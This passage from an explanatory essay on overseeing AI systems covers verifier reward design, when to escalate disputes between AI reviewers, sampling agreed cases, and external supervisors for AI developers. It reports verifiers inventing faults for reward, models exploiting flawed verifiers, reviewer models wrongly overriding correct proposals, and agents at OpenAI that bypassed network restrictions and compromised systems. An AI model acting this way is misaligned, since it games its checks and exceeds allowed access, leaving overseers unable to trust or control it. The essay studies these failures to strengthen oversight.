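To prevent this, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. A correct grade with an invented fault might then earn 1 × 0 = 0. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier was used both to reward the analyses and to measure their quality, so some of the increase may reflect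 analyses that scored higher without being better.

*CAPE* (2025) reports that a similar check reduced the rate at which verifiers invented faults from 19% to 4%. The check has to be reliable. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's findings with random verdicts, the biographies became slightly less accurate than they had been without any training. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adds a step that confirms that the passage the critic quotes contains the claim it attacks. Otherwise the critic could earn a reward for refuting a claim the other model never made.

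These checks are better at removing false objections than at revealing missed faults. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeek labelled new proofs automatically, counting a proof as correct if repeated reviews found no confirmed fault. Repeating the review doesn't help with a kind of fault that the verifier never recognises. A proof with such a fault is then used to train the next verifier as an example of a correct proof. The labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, so such mislabelling was probably uncommon, but Shao and colleagues give no rate.

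Some rewards also discourage objections that an overseer would want to hear. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic only if it identifies a real weakness, the other model follows its advice, and the work improves. This is sensible for a critic meant to help with revisions, but it gives the critic no reason to report faults that the other model can't fix, which a safety check should also do.

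### Comparing verdicts with outcomes

A developer can avoid some of these circular measurements by checking whether the accepted work was actually good. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turns written rules into programs that judge each output exactly. It then trains a model against seven deliberately damaged versions of the verifier while the exact version scores every output, which reveals the gap between the reward and the truth at each step. A developer with an exact verifier can usually train on it directly, so the method is mainly useful for learning which kinds of error a model will exploit.

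For ordinary software, the outcome is whether the code later fails or needs repair. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes at OpenAI now need follow-up fixes. They give no figures, and better code from the generator could also explain the drop.

Outcomes are also slow to collect. If 2% of accepted changes contain a serious fault, a developer must follow about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. Reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 400 changes, even if the developer knows the earlier rate exactly. The changes should be a random sample, not just those that drew complaints, but even a random sample will miss problems that take years to appear, such as a security hole that no attacker has found yet.

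## When to escalate a disagreement and who should decide it

An organisation may not learn for months whether the work it accepted was good, but it has to settle each objection much sooner. It can let the incumbent's decision stand, reverse it based on the challenger's objection alone, or send the case to an adjudicator. The best choice depends on how often the challenger is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

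### What a review is worth

Let *q* be the chance that the incumbent is wrong, given that the challenger has objected, and let *a* be the adjudicator's accuracy. A correct reversal avoids a loss *L*, a wrong reversal costs *F*, and the review itself costs *c*. A review produces a correct reversal with probability *qa* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*), so escalating is better than letting the decision stand when

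*q* · *a* · *L* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) · *F* > *c*

In the opening example of 1,000 proposals, 14 of the challenger's 59 objections were sound, so *q* is 14/59, or about 24%. The adjudicator was right 80% of the time. Suppose a bad approval causes a loss of 100 and a wrong refusal causes a loss of 10. Averaged over all objections, correct reversals then prevent a loss of 19.0 and wrong reversals cause a loss of 1.5, so a review is worthwhile if the loss from the review itself is less than about 17.

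The answer changes quickly with the assumptions. In this table *L* is always 100.

| Situation | *q* | *a* | *F* | A review pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 24% | 80% | 10 | 17.5 |
| Adjudicator guesses | 24% | 50% | 10 | 8.1 |
| Wrong refusals cost as much as bad approvals | 24% | 80% | 100 | 3.7 |
| The same, with a weaker adjudicator | 24% | 70% | 100 | Never pays |
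| Incumbent wrongly approves 2 proposals, not 20 | 3% | 80% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Incumbent wrongly approves 1 proposal | 1.5% | 80% | 10 | Never pays |

In the last two rows the challenger is as good as before. It still raises 45 mistaken objections, but it has hardly any errors left to find, so almost every reversal is a mistake.

The formula leaves out the option of automatically refusing whatever the challenger objects to. In the opening example, automatic refusal would gain 16.1 per objection without an adjudicator. A review gains 17.5 before its cost, so it is worth adding only if it costs less than about 1.4. An adjudicator who guesses would do worse than automatic refusal. If wrong refusals also cost 100, however, automatic refusal loses about 53 per objection. Adjudicators are therefore most valuable where wrong approvals and wrong refusals both do serious harm.

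A single accuracy figure can also hide a strong bias. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code written by AI agents, half of it wrong. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. A lenient adjudicator would dismiss most of a challenger's sound objections. The damage done by a strict one would depend on how harmful a wrong refusal is. An organisation can allow for this by measuring accuracy separately on sound and mistaken objections, and using each figure in its own half of the formula.

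The costs are harder to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, calculates the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. This method is practical but leaves out harm to people who aren't customers.

### Models that pass on hard cases

A model can also ask for help before anyone objects. Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for the problem of learning which cases a system should decide itself and which it should pass to an expert. If the expert is always right, the formula above reduces to escalating when the model's chance of error exceeds *c*/*L*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold. For example, if an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate whenever it is less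 than 75% sure.

One study found that models don't reliably judge when to escalate. Eight models made predictions about recorded decisions, such as loan approvals, and were told how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases. They then chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to escalate only when that accuracy was below 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, tended to escalate when it was below 91%. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated themselves in 66% of the conditions tested. Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%, so an organisation should tell its models the costs.

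*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a guarantee on how often model judges disagree with people about which of two answers is better. A cheap judge goes first and passes a pair to a stronger one if its confidence is below a threshold. The strongest judge may decline to answer. To set the thresholds, the researchers collect human verdicts on about 500 pairs. They start with a very strict threshold and loosen it step by step, each time calculating an upper confidence limit on the judge's rate of disagreement with people, and stop before that limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10%, and at some threshold the judge decides 200 of the labelled pairs and disagrees with people on 20. The observed rate is 10%, but the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold is too loose.

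The method met its target of 85% agreement on chatbot conversations in 91% of 1,000 random trials, as designed. Setting GPT-4's threshold by the observed agreement rate alone met the target in only 54% of trials. But the method's judges answered 63% of the pairs, and somebody else would have had to decide the rest.

The guarantee requires that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, and that errors become more common as confidence falls. It still held when the new answers came from different models, but it would be much less reliable if someone deliberately produced cases unlike the labelled ones. It also covers only the average, so a judge could meet the target while getting every case of some rare and dangerous kind wrong. The target is agreement with people, who may make the same mistakes as the judge.

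Tests with 2026 models had similar results. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used JEV, a very cheap judge that returns probabilities but no text, and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6. JEV escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, JEV had to escalate 74% to match GPT-6. JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one.

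How much human review an AI system needs depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 AI systems on auditing 750 clinical cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% because its stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. The researchers assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but did not measure this. Under that assumption, no escalation policy in the study could exceed 90% accuracy, however well the AI system recognized its own limits.

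When to escalate also matters on long tasks. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent chooses at each step whether to hand the task to a stronger model or carry on, and carrying on reveals more about whether the agent is likely to succeed.

### Waiting, blocking and advising

Holding a disputed action during the review is the better default when the action is hard to undo and a delay would do little harm. A payment can usually wait an hour, but a trade may be pointless by then, and a deleted database may be impossible to restore. In the opening example, letting disputed approvals go ahead during the review would risk an expected loss of up to 24 per case (24% of 100), while a short delay should cause a smaller loss than the 10 from a complete refusal. The organisation also needs a rule for when no adjudicator replies. Treating silence as consent keeps work moving, but it approves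 every action that an overloaded adjudicator doesn't get to.

Letting the challenger make the final decision is riskier. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), one model proposed one of seven policies and a second model reviewed the choice. A policy was correct if it was the best for everyone among those that kept a protected group's loss within a limit. Ali applied the same reviews under two rules. The first made the reviewer's recommendation final. The second, an "evidence gate", accepted the recommendation only if a program confirmed that the original proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't.

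When the two reviewers, the small models Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, had the final decision, both replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate prevented all of these changes and still let through every fully correct repair of a proposal that broke the limit. But it also blocked improvements to proposals that obeyed the limit without being the best available. This had little effect on the policy tasks, but on a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, it lowered accuracy on such proposals by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 88 with Mistral. A gate is therefore better suited to a challenger that looks for clear violations than to one that looks for the best option, and it needs a rule that a program can check.

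Ali also let the reviewers keep a proposal, replace it or escalate. In 288 reviews, neither Mistral nor Qwen escalated. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, while Qwen kept them all but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. With models like these, the organisation should set the conditions for escalation rather than leave the choice to the model.

*AskALCF* (2026), a support system for supercomputer users, restricts its challenger in a similar way. A set of rules and a model judge both classify what went wrong in a conversation, and they disagreed on 16.3% of 2,169 turns. The developers couldn't simply accept the judge's verdict when its confidence was high, because its confidence was often highest where the two already agreed. Instead, they let the judge overturn the rules only in seven named situations.

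A temporary hold falls between advice and a veto: the challenger can pause an action, but only the adjudicator can permanently reject it. The hold should expire or go to someone else if nobody rules on it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends similar limits for institutional vetoes: a right of appeal to an independent body, conditions for lifting the veto, a date for reconsidering it, and revision when new evidence appears.

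### What the adjudicator sees and records

An adjudicator who knows whether a person or a machine objected may defer to a colleague or discount a machine, as may have happened in the arbitration of mammograms. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a test of AI-written content, a third reviewer assessed 201 disputed texts without seeing the earlier scores. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, instead gives the human reviewer each judge's verdict and confidence, with a summary of why the judges disagree.

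Full blinding, where the adjudicator sees neither the arguments nor who made them, can hide the one detail that the challenger noticed. For high-stakes decisions, the adjudicator can first give a verdict on the case alone, then read the arguments with the names removed and decide whether to change it. Comparing the two verdicts across cases also shows how often the arguments changed the adjudicator's mind. For routine disputes, this is probably too slow, and removing the names is enough.

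Written reasons also take time, though one sentence is enough in most cases. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations record important decisions before acting on them, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. If someone writes the objection down only afterwards, the record can't show that it could have changed the decision. A written answer to a warning also protects people who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the danger that people who fear blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

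### More objections than reviewers can handle

If reviewers receive 59 objections and have time for 20, they should start with those that offer the largest expected gain per minute of review. If they took objections in order of arrival, many trivial disputes could delay a serious one, and someone who wanted to get a bad proposal through could raise trivial disputes to cause that delay.

A queue also makes escalation less worthwhile, because each new case delays those behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that, in their model, the best policy escalates less readily as the queue grows. For example, it might escalate any answer with less than an 80% chance of being right when the queue is empty, but only those below 50% when the queue is long. The paper's thresholds depend on the costs and on how fast the experts work. The proof assumes that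 the experts are always right, but tired reviewers probably make mistakes, which is another reason to send them fewer cases.

Cases that drop out of the queue still need a decision. Refusing them automatically is safer where a bad approval would be far worse than a wrong refusal; otherwise, letting them proceed is safer. Either way, the organisation should count them, or its backlog will look like a fall in disagreement.

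### Sampling the cases on which everyone agrees

None of these rules helps with false agreement, because there is no objection to escalate. In the opening example, the incumbent and challenger both accept 861 proposals, and 6 of those are bad. The only way to estimate how many are bad is to have someone check a random sample of the agreed cases.

If the reviewers find no errors in 300 such cases, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The limit after *n* clean cases is about 3/*n*. A 1% limit may be too high for a system that approves 10,000 actions a day, since it allows 100 bad ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases. These limits assume that the reviewers recognise every error. If they would notice only half, 300 clean cases put the limit at about 2%. The reviewers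 should not know the earlier verdicts. If the challenger reviews only approvals, the sample should also include refusals.

Sampling also tests the estimates behind the escalation rule. In the model that Saketos and colleagues studied, the system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the answer to an expert. If it overestimates the accuracy of one kind of answer, it stops sending those answers and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm addresses this by assuming the worst about kinds of answer it has seldom tested. On medical questions, answers that a small model gave 20 times out of 20 were right only 79% of the time, and a policy that took such agreement at face value did far worse than one that learned from the experts.

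Reviewers can find more errors per hour by concentrating on suspicious agreements. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* describes a detector that uses two models' internal activity to rank the claims they both accept. Given one false agreement and one correct one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new ones. Guessing would score 50% on either. A ranked sample is a useful addition to the random one but can't replace it, because it can't reliably show how many errors remain among the claims that the detector ranks as less suspicious.

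### Disputes with senior people and developers

A routine dispute can go to any competent person with no stake in the answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overseers who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. If the same dispute keeps recurring, it should go to the developers, because ruling on each case does not fix the cause.

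An adjudicator is harder to find when the incumbent is powerful. Managers at JPMorgan could ignore breaches of their own limits because nobody below them could overrule them. A dispute with a senior manager should therefore go to someone that manager can't dismiss, promote or overrule, such as a board's risk committee. If the dispute is with the company's leaders, for instance over whether an AI developer should release its own model, there may be nobody inside the company who qualifies.

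Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the decision to an outside supervisor. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, but neither said who outside the companies could block a decision. Under the proposal, the supervisor could block three actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. A concern would go to a named executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

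The best argument for giving an outside body the power to stop a developer is that the developer's leaders have too much money and prestige at stake to judge their own case. This power also makes milder measures work better, since a company has more reason to respond to a warning if an order may follow. Bank supervisors, for example, rarely need to use their strongest powers.

However, outsiders usually know less about the system than the people who built it, so their decisions may be less accurate. Wrongly stopping a major release could cost billions and delay something useful. Outsiders also depend on the developer for information, and many will have worked for a developer or hope to. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. Outsiders may also not use the power they have. The Swiss regulator criticised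 Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The incident behind much of this debate is a good argument for giving outsiders time and access, but a weaker one for giving them a veto. Between May and July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with the power to stop the tests would have needed to understand the traffic better than the engineers did.

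Rosenbacke and colleagues concede most of these problems. They suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a fast appeal, and a public record of every override. Nobody has tried the scheme, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Still, the escalation rule supports a narrow version of it. A mistaken week-long stop does far less harm than a mistaken ban, while the loss from an irreversible error is the same in either case, so even a moderately accurate outsider could do more good than harm with a temporary stop. This reasoning doesn't extend to ordinary product decisions, which a company can usually reverse.

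### Records that show whether the challenger earns its place

An organisation that runs a challenger for years should be able to fill in a table like this one, which uses the numbers from the opening example.

| Record | Example | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Objections raised | 59 | The log of disputes |
| Objections upheld | 20 | The adjudicator's rulings |
| Reversals later proved wrong | 9 | A blind second review of refused proposals |
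| Sound objections dismissed | 3 | What later happened to the approved proposals |
| Errors both missed | 6 | The random sample of agreed cases, scaled up |
| Work done | 920 checks, 59 reviews | Time sheets or computing bills |

The number of objections upheld is the easiest measure to collect and the most misleading, since nearly half of these 20 were mistakes. The number of errors found can also mislead. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own work detected the most errors, but their final answers became no more accurate. A cheaper reviewer from another model family improved the answers most.

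The calculation should also include the challenger's running costs. At the costs used above, the 59 reviews are worth about 1,030 before expenses. If each review costs 5 and each of the 920 checks costs 0.5, the net gain is about 275. If each check costs 1 instead, there is a net loss of about 185, even though every escalation was worth making.

The log should also record the verdict each judge reached before seeing the other's, as *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) suggests, because if one judge copies the other, there is no disagreement left to escalate. If the initial verdicts differ more often than the final ones, the challenger is detecting errors but then deferring to the incumbent, and hiding the incumbent's decision for longer will help more than using a better model.
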